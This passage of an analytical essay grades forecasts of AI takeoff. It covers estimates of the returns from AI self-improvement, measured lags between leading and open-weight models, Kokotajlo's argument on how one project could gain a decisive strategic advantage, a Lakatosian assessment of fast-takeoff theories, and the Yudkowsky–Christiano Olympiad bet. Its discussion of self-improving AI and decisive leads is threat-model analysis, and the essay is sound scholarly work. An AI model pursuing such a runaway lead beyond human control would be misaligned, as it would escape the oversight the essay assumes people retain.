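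Their numbers imply an r of about 0.6, since

r = 1 × 6.5 × ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.56

The result depends more on its assumptions than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | r |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.6 |
| AI made researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| Researchers' work is only a third of research effort | 0.2 |
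| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure "very likely" an overestimate and note that research involves more than labor, so the second and third rows correct for both. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers that found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

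The last two rows raise r instead. An average over 16 points doesn't show when the gain came, and they accept that recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. The tenfold rate comes from one of the estimates they list. If research effort has grown faster than threefold since then, as OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests, r would come back down. The corrections could also cancel out. If the gain was concentrated in the last 8 points but was only twofold, r would again be about 0.6.

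Most of the plausible combinations put r below 1, but the calculation can't rule out a value above 1. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Better data would help a great deal, and the companies already have some of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A useful start might be to survey staff on how much faster their team would move with the new model than with the last one.

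### Who says that it has begun

Several companies and researchers appear to contradict each other about self-improvement because they define it differently. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet", referring to AI that designs and develops its successor without people. In September, it wrote that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves", in a passage quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Both statements can be true, since the second describes only partial automation. A few days before the second statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, so the company evidently saw reason to worry before full automation.

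Clark distinguishes two versions of AI self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to design its own successor. In the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories begin to see their productivity speed up in a compounding way. In May 2026 he gave a 60 percent chance that an AI would be powerful enough to build its successor alone by the end of 2028. Forecasters in a METR study from August 2025 gave lower chances to a different event, that the growth of effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Clark's forecast could come true with little change in that growth if each new generation of AI were harder to improve than the last.

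OpenAI's leadership also treats the matter as urgent. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a post at the same time as the company's account of the research intern. In it, he described the dangers of faster progress and called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules.

Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development but doubts that this can lead to runaway improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway process needs each model to bring bigger improvements than the last, without the loop losing efficiency. He thinks friction prevents this, and that the more agents and computing power a company uses, the more of their work is repeated or lost. He expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. In Burtsev's terms, he is saying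 that χ, the fraction of each gain that survives, falls as companies scale up.

Companies could check this prediction. If Lambert is right, each of the 30,000 agents Anthropic runs at once should contribute much less than each of the first thousand did. Anthropic's figures so far cover the number of agents and the work they take on, but not what an additional agent adds. Favaro and Clark admit that code review has become a bottleneck, which supports Lambert's view, but they think organizations may get better at fixing such bottlenecks. They also argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, which Claude already does well.

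### A verdict for each definition

| Definition of the trigger | Has it occurred? | Effect on the forecast of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to AI research | Yes, no later than 2024 | Graders can test it now |
| AI does most of AI research | For code at Anthropic, yes; by Cotra's test, no | Still called off, perhaps not for long |
| AI makes progress at least twice as fast for a sustained period | Not shown, and probably not | Still called off |
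| Each gain yields an equal further gain | Probably not, but the estimate is weak | Still called off |

Graders can't score the forecast until they know how soon after the trigger the lead must appear. Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff of two years. If AI's first contributions in 2024 were the trigger, those two years run out in 2026, and without a decisive lead the most confident forecasters would get the largest penalties. If the trigger is defined strictly enough to exclude those contributions, only their forecasts of its date count.

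Critics can therefore easily refute a forecast that uses the first row's definition, but hardly anyone made such a forecast. Yudkowsky's 2008 conditional should be scored with the definition in the last row, and Bostrom's account of the crossover with the one in the second. Hanson and Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, so their forecasts don't depend on a single trigger, and graders can compare them with the intermediate stages.

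Believers in a decisive lead can abuse the choice of definition just as easily. Someone who said in 2025 that coding agents were the start of self-improvement can't switch to a stricter definition in 2027 just because no project has pulled ahead. The definition in the last row is especially easy to abuse this way, because r is hard to measure and so it is hard to show that any project has crossed the threshold. A believer who relies on it should name a measurement that would convince them it had been crossed, such as new models that, over several generations, make their developer's research 15 percent more productive for each point on Epoch's index.

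A grader can test whether someone is defining the trigger in good faith by imagining the opposite result. Suppose Anthropic had suddenly moved years ahead of every rival in August 2026, when Claude was leading 26 percent of its research. A believer who would have claimed this as a success must accept that the trigger had occurred, so the lack of such a lead counts against them. A critic who would have dismissed it as ordinary competition because people still directed the research can't treat the same research as the trigger when no lead appears.

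## What the spread of techniques between laboratories shows about later leads

Premise 4 holds that once AI research sustains itself, the leader gains faster than rivals can copy. If AI research does not yet sustain itself, nobody can test this directly. But researchers can already measure how quickly rivals catch up, and ask how much of that catching up would continue in a faster and more secretive race.

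### How close the race is

Most measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous because the open model only has to come out ahead in 5 percent of simulated comparisons. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, which fits the longer lag better because the frontier moves about 15 points a year.

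The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. According to one analysis on LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

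*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that recent open models are about as good at hacking as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The best of the open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests general ability. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model released six months earlier and put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

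Premise 4 is mainly about the leader's closest rival, and that gap is smaller. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index from February 2024 to June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was seven weeks older, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

The count makes the lead look less secure than it is, because it includes cases where a company's new model overtook one of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months without a break. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader.

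### How techniques spread

Diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader to its rivals, has at least six channels. Some depend on openness, and others on people having time to learn from one another.

| Channel | Under secrecy | At a much faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ends | Falls behind, since papers take weeks to write and absorb |
| Staff moves | Continue, though companies can limit what each person knows | Matter less, since what people know goes out of date sooner |
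| Training on a rival's outputs | Ends if outsiders can't use the model | Keeps up fairly well, since machines do most of the work |
| Open weights | End for new models, but existing copies remain | Spread within hours but lose their value quickly |
| Shared suppliers | Continue unless the leader buys up the supply or a government blocks sales | Can't expand quickly, which also slows the leader |
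| Knowing that something is possible | Continues while rivals can see results | Works at once, but rivals still have to find the method |

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, says that leading American laboratories now rarely publish their advances, while Chinese ones often do. It also says that Chinese developers appear to rely heavily on American models, both to generate training data and to learn which problems are worth working on. If so, their short lag depends on access to American models, which the leading laboratories could partly restrict.

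### A four-month lag at ten times the pace

At 15 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If AI progressed ten times as fast and rivals were still four months behind, the gap would be 50 points, about twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. (Nobody knows how much power 50 points would bring, because the index summarizes test scores.)

Rivals could speed up too, since they would have their own AI researchers and could use AI to work out what the leader had done. If the lag shrank tenfold, to 12 days, the gap would stay at 5 points.

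Faster copying would keep the gap from growing only if almost all of the delay could be shortened. Suppose half of the four-month delay is research that AI makes ten times as fast, and the other half is waiting for chips, new staff or the leader's next release. The delay falls to 2.2 months, but the gap grows to 27.5 points. Even if only a tenth of the delay can't be shortened, the gap nearly doubles, to 9.5 points.

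There is some early evidence on whether lags shrink as progress speeds up. AISI measured a lag in hacking skills of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. If progress in hacking sped up by a factor of 1.75, as growth in the length of tasks AI can complete did, the lag would have had to fall from eight months, the middle of the 2025 range, to about four and a half to keep the gap in skill constant. The middle of the 2026 range is five and a half months, so on that assumption rivals almost kept up.

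The broader index doesn't show the same improvement. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, slightly less than in 2026. The margin of error for the 2026 gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so the change may be noise. Neither comparison covers anything close to a tenfold acceleration.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive lead in a gradual, shared takeoff began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A country thirty years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered the world. If AI brought progress 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be three years to about four months.

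Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project might get that far ahead. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with and pulls further ahead of the second-best project, even though the rest of the world together discovers more. He didn't think leaks would speed up 10- or 100-fold, because people would still run the laboratories. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four years longer to build its own bomb.

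Christiano doubted that a project could keep so much secret and still pull ahead, because in an economy growing that fast, companies that sold their technology would soon have far more money for research than one that hoarded it. Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead this way, but remained skeptical that a company could.

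Kokotajlo later revisited the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"). The table shows the forces he listed there, including one he had originally missed.

| Forces that shorten a lead | Forces that lengthen a lead |
|---|---|
| A project that doesn't sell its discoveries earns less and may lose to projects that do | Only the leader can use the discoveries it keeps secret |
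| Spies, hackers, leaks and defectors | Large companies can lobby for rules that keep competitors out |
| General progress speeds up (the force he had missed) | A known leader attracts talent and investment more easily |
| | More users may provide more data, which improves the product |

He mistook a lead in secret discoveries for a lead in time. Suppose every project gains 10 discoveries a month and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, so it is three months ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, rivals gain 100 a month and can make up those 30 in nine days. The leader would now need 300 secret discoveries to be three months ahead.

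Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically. In the earlier arithmetic, the gap grows to 50 points if each laboratory's progress comes from its own work, and stays much closer to 5 if most progress comes from sources the laboratories share.

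Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument supported almost the opposite conclusion. In a shared takeoff, keeping a three-year lead would be nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He still considered a decisive lead possible, and thought a single company could probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. When a reader asked whether power might depend on the number of secrets rather than on time, he allowed that it might. The original argument would still fail, because faster public research does little to increase the leader's stock of secrets.

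Even without the correction, the race of 2026 would be too close for his original argument to hold in most cases. Four months at 10 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution equals only about three years of progress at the original pace, and it would equal thirty years only at nearly 100 times the pace. A rival seven weeks behind would be at most about 13 years behind by the same measure.

Kokotajlo's correction weakens Yudkowsky's version of premise 4 less, because an AI that improves itself inside one company makes all of its progress through private work. Under the correction, premise 4 depends on what share of the leader's progress is private, and that share could rise sharply after the trigger.

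Some forces that lengthen a lead are already visible. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, and judges that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, have failed to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes the front-runners' success partly to a loop in which early success brings investment, customers and talent. This suggests money and chips alone aren't enough to copy a leader. The judgment about Google may be too harsh, since its Gemini 3 Pro briefly topped the Epoch index in late 2025.

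### Whether AI systems can share what they have learned

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether one AI could use what another had learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult even for two AIs with the same design. If both saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on their own concepts of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge on a few. He expected AI to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

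Hanson was right that designs would spread between laboratories. Nearly all leading language models are now transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so a better way to build or train one is likely to help every laboratory that learns of it. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2011 that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

The record on sharing what networks have learned is more mixed. Researchers can sometimes combine the skills of two networks by averaging the strengths of their connections, but generally only if the networks shared the early part of their training. They have also attached image models to language models. Yet companies still train most new models without reusing what older ones learned. One participant in a later discussion counted this as a success for Yudkowsky.

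Rivals have worked around incompatible internal concepts by training their models on a stronger model's outputs. Hobbyists, for example, used GPT-4 to write examples, then trained versions of Meta's smaller LLaMA models on them. This works because both models can read and write English. The method transfers only what appears in the stronger model's answers, and it requires access to that model.

Incompatible designs have done little to keep improvements from spreading between laboratories, though Yudkowsky expected them to. Company secrecy has partly replaced them as a barrier. Secrecy lets more through than a technical barrier would, but the leading laboratory can tighten it whenever it chooses.

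### Restricted releases

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview largely to itself and let outsiders use it only for cybersecurity. Second Thoughts points out that this gave Anthropic's engineers a better coding tool than anyone else had. Rivals without access also couldn't train on its answers. If leaders regularly keep their best models in-house, one of the fastest ways for techniques to spread will become more limited just as AI becomes more useful for research.

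There are hints that this is happening. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, and suggests that training on rivals' outputs may explain the weakness. AISI had already warned that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

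But that jump is also evidence against a lasting lead for Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Mythos Preview appeared. With so little time and no access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied it. The two companies probably reached similar results independently, with similar chips, methods and staff, and secrecy does little to prevent that. One company could still pull ahead if AI itself became the most important input to research, because the leader would then have a better input than its rivals.

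Restricted releases also make the race harder to measure. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so a leader that kept its best systems secret could move far ahead while the index still showed a close race. Published scores would then be least reliable just when premise 4 might be coming true.

### How much the close race counts

Seventeen new models took the lead in little more than two years, but these changes aren't independent pieces of evidence. The same few companies produced most of them, with similar chips and methods, while people still directed the research. Treating the changes as independent would overstate the evidence. Even a factor of 1.2 per change in favor of the view that rivals will keep up would multiply to a factor of 22 across all 17.

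A better estimate separates two kinds of reasons for believing premise 4. Some should already apply, such as the idea that a leader's insights are hard to copy. Others apply only after the trigger, such as the idea that an AI working in private will advance faster than rivals can copy it. Suppose today's close race had a 90 percent chance of happening if rivals will keep up after the trigger, but only a 30 percent chance if premise 4 is true for the first kind of reason. If premise 4 is true for the second kind, the chance is still 90 percent, because these reasons don't apply yet.

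If an observer divides her belief in premise 4 evenly between the two kinds of reason, the close race has a 60 percent chance under that premise. The likelihood ratio is then 90 to 60, or 1.5, in favor of rivals keeping up. The ratio is about 2.1 if she puts four fifths of her belief on the first kind, and about 1.15 if she puts one fifth there. These inputs are guesses, but ignoring either kind would be hard to justify, since Yudkowsky's expectation of incompatible designs belongs to the first and Bostrom's crossover to the second. A ratio between about 1.2 and 2 is reasonable.

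With an even split, the ratio can never exceed 2, however often the lead changes hands before the trigger, because those changes can eliminate at most the half of her belief that predicted an early lead, leaving the half that predicted a close race. Someone who began 60 percent confident in premise 4 would fall to 50 percent at a ratio of 1.5 and to 43 percent at a ratio of 2.

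## Whether fast-takeoff theories have progressed or degenerated

Likelihood ratios compare theories that stay the same while the evidence comes in, but believers in fast takeoff have changed theirs. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a small team with deep insights to build the decisive AI. His colleagues now accept that large companies may build it by accident, using networks nobody understands. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a change like this is an honest correction or an excuse.

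### Hard core and protective belt

Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if its supporters say in advance what observation would make them give it up. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) replied that good scientists don't do this. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept the law of gravitation and checked whether the atmosphere had bent the planet's light, or supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Newton's theory couldn't properly explain even the moon's motion when he published it, yet Lakatos considered it the most powerful theory science had produced.

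Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single claims. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary claims, such as how many planets there are, which supporters revise when an observation conflicts with the programme's predictions.

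A programme progresses if its revisions lead to novel predictions and some of them come true, and it degenerates if its revisions only explain what people already know. A prediction is novel if nobody had imagined the predicted fact or if rival theories contradicted it. In 1686 most people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had a little-known theory that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley used it to calculate, from a short stretch of one comet's path, when that comet would return. It came back about seventy years later.

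Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society. Marxists explained why it came in Russia instead, and they also explained the later uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague. Lakatos complained that they had "cooked up" all of these explanations after the event.

### Four revisions since 2008

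Dividing the fast-takeoff view into a core and a belt is an interpretation, and the view's supporters might draw the line elsewhere. The natural candidate for the core is the claim that an AI that improves itself past some threshold will make a fast, local jump. The belt then contains Yudkowsky's claims about how developers would get there.

| Claim in 2008 | Later version | What the later version rules out |
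|---|---|---|
| Programmers design a clean "seed AI" that can rewrite itself | People may "fumble their way" to powerful AI with opaque networks | Nothing, since it says only what may happen |
| A small team builds it | One laboratory can pull far ahead with private chips and expertise | A close race, but only if the claim applies before the threshold |
| Modest hardware is enough | Modest hardware would be enough for a better design | An early end to gains in efficiency, which rivals don't expect either |
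| AI changes the economy little beforehand | Regulation and bottlenecks hold back growth until takeoff | A four-year doubling of world output before takeoff |

The second revision comes from Yudkowsky's reaction to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. He pointed out that nobody else could simply build one, either because Google had special chips or because its laboratory DeepMind had rare expertise. He concluded that a single laboratory could pull far ahead even without self-improvement. This was a risky prediction when applied to general AI, and it has done badly so far, because the leading language models have usually held first place for only weeks. A supporter can limit the claim to the period after the threshold, but then it adds nothing to the core.

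Only the fourth revision clearly forbids something that a rival expects. In 2021 Yudkowsky named three events that he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: a four-year doubling of the world economy, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought the $10 trillion would come only after people had already confronted the danger from AI, so only the doubling clearly separated their forecasts. It hasn't happened, but hardly anyone expected it by 2026. Lakatos gave theories credit only for unexpected predictions, so by his standard Yudkowsky has earned little credit for this one.

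Yudkowsky's colleagues have also loosened the theory's core by allowing for thresholds other than self-improvement, which lets more outcomes confirm the theory without adding any that would refute it. One participant on their side made a firmer prediction, saying they would be "extremely surprised" by a method that produced a human-level astrophysicist but could not also produce a human-level biochemist. Today's general models fit that prediction, but Christiano could accept it too, since a method can be general and still improve gradually.

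### What the threshold ruled out

The core itself implied something that people could check before takeoff. Christiano had argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolution. He wrote that for AI, the mediocre stage would therefore come a month before the great one, or possibly an hour before. The essay elsewhere equates seven million years of evolution with one year of AI research. On that scale, 10,000 years is about twelve hours, so a month is longer than the analogy implies.

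By any ordinary standard, AI has been mediocre at AI research for longer than a month. Anthropic's researchers reported large gains from Claude in March 2026, and half a year later people still directed the work. If "mediocre" covers this kind of help, Yudkowsky was wrong about the one-month gap. He can reply that an AI is mediocre at self-improvement only when it can make some progress alone, and that no AI has reached that stage. This reply is consistent with what he wrote in 2008, but it moves the test so close to the takeoff that the result would come too late to help anyone. He also offered the one-month gap as part of an argument by analogy, so a grader should give it less weight than a dated forecast.

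The same essay considers a stronger claim that Yudkowsky might make, that no AI could do two thirds of the work in groundbreaking AI research without being able to do all of it. Its author doubted this because in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. Without a claim like this, the fast view has to assume a landscape "full of gaps", in which AI helps a little, then stops becoming more helpful, and then becomes superintelligent. No such gap has appeared, and Claude's part in Anthropic's research has grown quickly. The essay's author was guessing at how Yudkowsky might defend his view, so the two-thirds claim's poor record doesn't count against Yudkowsky personally.

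Another way to protect the theory from refutation is to distinguish today's self-improvement from the kind the theory describes. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction in an interview with Wiblin and thinks today's version probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. If he is right, the theory's core remains untested. Its supporters would then need to explain how developers get from the systems they are building to the kind in the theory.

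### The Olympiad bet

Believers in fast takeoff cite AlphaGo more often than any other success, but none of them can claim to have predicted it. Yudkowsky said that he would not have predicted it and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. The best candidate for a successful novel prediction is his bet with Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high-school students.

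When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed an AI gold medal in November 2021, Christiano first thought it was well over five years away and gave it less than a 4 percent chance by the end of 2025. He raised his estimate to 8 percent after going through ten past papers, because he could imagine a machine winning gold on two of them and it looked hard but possible on four more. Forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8 percent at the time. Yudkowsky doubled their figure to at least 16 percent.

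*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet on whether an AI that existed before the International Mathematical Olympiad would earn gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was credibility, measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. The scoring used probabilities of 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI earned gold (16/8 = 2), and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did (92/84 ≈ 1.1).

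In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level results at the International Math Olympiad (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company reports that three former medalists graded its experimental model's answers and gave it 35 of 42 points for solving five of the six problems. Christiano had already said, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. That market resolved to yes, and a commenter on his original post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

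Yudkowsky won the bet, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Based on this bet alone, an observer who had trusted the two men equally as forecasters would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. But Christiano stopped recommending a factor of 2 after a commenter argued that 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little thought either man had put into the question.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social conditions limit AI more than the smooth growth of computing power does. That update implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3 between the two theories of takeoff. Combined with his overall 8 percent probability of a gold medal, it means he gave gold about a 13 percent chance if takeoff would be hard and 6 percent if it would not.

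Even this probably gives the hard core too much credit. No AI improved itself to win the medal, and Yudkowsky did not base his 16 percent on any claim about what happens when an AI improves itself. He thought that a trick like the one behind AlphaGo remained to be found for theorem proving, and that even experts can't reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead. Someone who considers self-improvement impossible could believe both. One commenter gave gold a 30 percent chance on "just an intuition" that it would be easier than most people expected, and so beat Yudkowsky by nearly as large a factor as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

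The medal also arrived fairly gradually. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that Google's result had only realized potential that was already visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one problem of medium difficulty when given four attempts, and earned much of the credit on two easier ones. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, near the 90th percentile of his forecast by his own account, but fast progress is different from a sudden jump. The pace surprised insiders too. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30 percent on an easier set of mathematics problems by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

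How the two men chose the question also matters. Yudkowsky picked the forecast of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and Christiano suspects that people overestimate how hard tasks are in fields they know well. Before the result, Christiano had also noted that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no real trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. By the time the medal came, one commenter had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

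An observer can discount the bet accordingly. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the two forecasts differed because of their theories of takeoff. If they did, gold had a 16 percent chance under the fast theory and 8 percent under the slow one. If they didn't, it had an 8 percent chance under both. The weighted averages are 10 percent for the fast theory and 8 percent for the slow one, a ratio of 1.25. Her one in four is a guess, but a number near certainty would be hard to justify.

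By Lakatos's standard the bet is a modest success for the claim that the future is hard to predict, and it hardly counts for the hard core. Halley said when the comet would return. Yudkowsky thought that the medal probably would not come in time, and was merely less sure of this than Christiano. (Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that in 2025 every model failed problem 6, usually the hardest. Yudkowsky put no number on that question, so it can't separate them.)

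### Hanson and Christiano by the same rules

Hanson's hard core is that progress comes from many contributors and spreads among them, so no single project leaves the rest behind. His protective belt has fared at least as badly as Yudkowsky's. He expected brain emulations to come first, which now looks wrong. He also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. He was right that an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge but wrong about how it would get it, since today's models pick it up from text.

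But Hanson's core beliefs about innovation led directly to one good prediction, that AI designs would converge. This was novel in Lakatos's sense because Yudkowsky expected designs to stay incompatible.

AlphaGo Zero was an anomaly for Hanson. A single laboratory had built a fairly simple system that discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson could reply that Go is a closed game in which a program can generate its own experience, while the real world contains many facts that an AI must learn from outside. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching whether it failed. It has held up fairly well, since language models acquired their general knowledge from human writing, but Hanson can't take much credit for it because Yudkowsky formulated it.

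AlphaGo was also a problem for Christiano's theory. Its core claim is that weaker versions of a valuable technology arrive before the strong one, because many people are trying to profit from it. Before DeepMind, Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on Elo, a rating scale for players. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After some corrections, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero had come ten years ahead of schedule.

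He explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had been working on Go. Lakatos would ask whether this explanation predicts anything, and it predicts that there should be far fewer jumps like AlphaGo if investors put trillions of dollars into AI. Investment has since grown enormously, and Epoch's index of general ability has risen at a fairly steady rate. The jump in hacking skills in April 2026 may be an exception, though no single company pulled ahead as a result.

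Christiano's second success is a 2022 prediction about how AI would begin to automate AI research. He predicted that it would program and run experiments much as people do, taking small steps, trying many things, and relying heavily on human oversight. By his account, his opponents expected an AI's improvements to itself to look very unlike ordinary research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described something close to what he predicted. The success is limited to the early stage of automation, and the contrast with his opponents depends on his description of their view.

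He lost the Olympiad bet, and AI still earns less than he would have expected from systems this capable. Both results count against him, but his excuse for the bet is better than most, because more than three years before the result he had pointed out how little was being invested in theorem proving. He has no comparable defense for AI's low earnings.

Christiano's programme has therefore progressed the most. Hanson's has lost most of its auxiliary hypotheses but has one real success. The fast-takeoff programme has degenerated only mildly since 2008. Most of its revisions accommodated deep learning without making new predictions that could fail, and the one revision that did make such a prediction has not yet been tested.

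### How long to wait

A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos never said how long its supporters may wait. He thought a new programme might need decades before it had any success. His friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, objected that if it is reasonable to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it is hard to see why waiting eleven would be unreasonable, and that without a time limit supporters never have to give up. Lakatos had promised to answer Feyerabend's ideas in print but died in February 1974 before writing his reply (Motterlini 2013).

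Feyerabend's objection is a good one against using Lakatos to reject fast-takeoff theories for good. It matters less for a grader, who only has to say how each programme has done so far. Lakatos thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to turn it around, as long as its supporters kept the record public. Eighteen years is also short by his standards, since Halley's prediction took about seventy to come true. Governments and donors have to decide sooner than that, and they need odds, which Lakatos's method doesn't supply.

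Supporters of fast takeoff can also object that the method is unfair to them. Newton's theory covered every planet and comet, so it had many chances to succeed, whereas theirs is about one event. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from earlier technologies. That expectation leaves him little to predict about the years before AGI.

Their search for bets partly supports this objection. They looked for an event Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could lose too, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, and suggested that Yudkowsky should win if, for example, the economy grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. But he admitted that a bet that pays out only just before the end of the world is unsatisfying. Evidence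 from small disagreements also accumulates slowly. Christiano calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance, Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent, and none happened, the evidence would favor him by a factor of two in total.

A theory with few chances to predict will have few successes, but that doesn't explain why its supporters added so few predictions that could fail each time they revised it. Someone who now expects opaque networks to cross the threshold could say, for instance, how many months will pass between AI leading most of a company's research and people no longer contributing to it. If they still say one month, companies may be able to test that within a few years. If they say thirty, they now expect a jump slow enough that Christiano might not disagree.

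## How graders of past forecasts have handled unmet conditions

Like believers in fast takeoff, some political forecasters say a result they predicted didn't happen because a condition wasn't met. People who grade political forecasts have heard this explanation for decades. Some have asked experts to commit to numbers in advance, and others have excluded the affected forecasts. Graders of AI forecasts have to make similar choices, which partly determine which forecasters score better.

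### Tetlock's experts and their defenses

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. He asked experts questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Many had trouble beating random guesses, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

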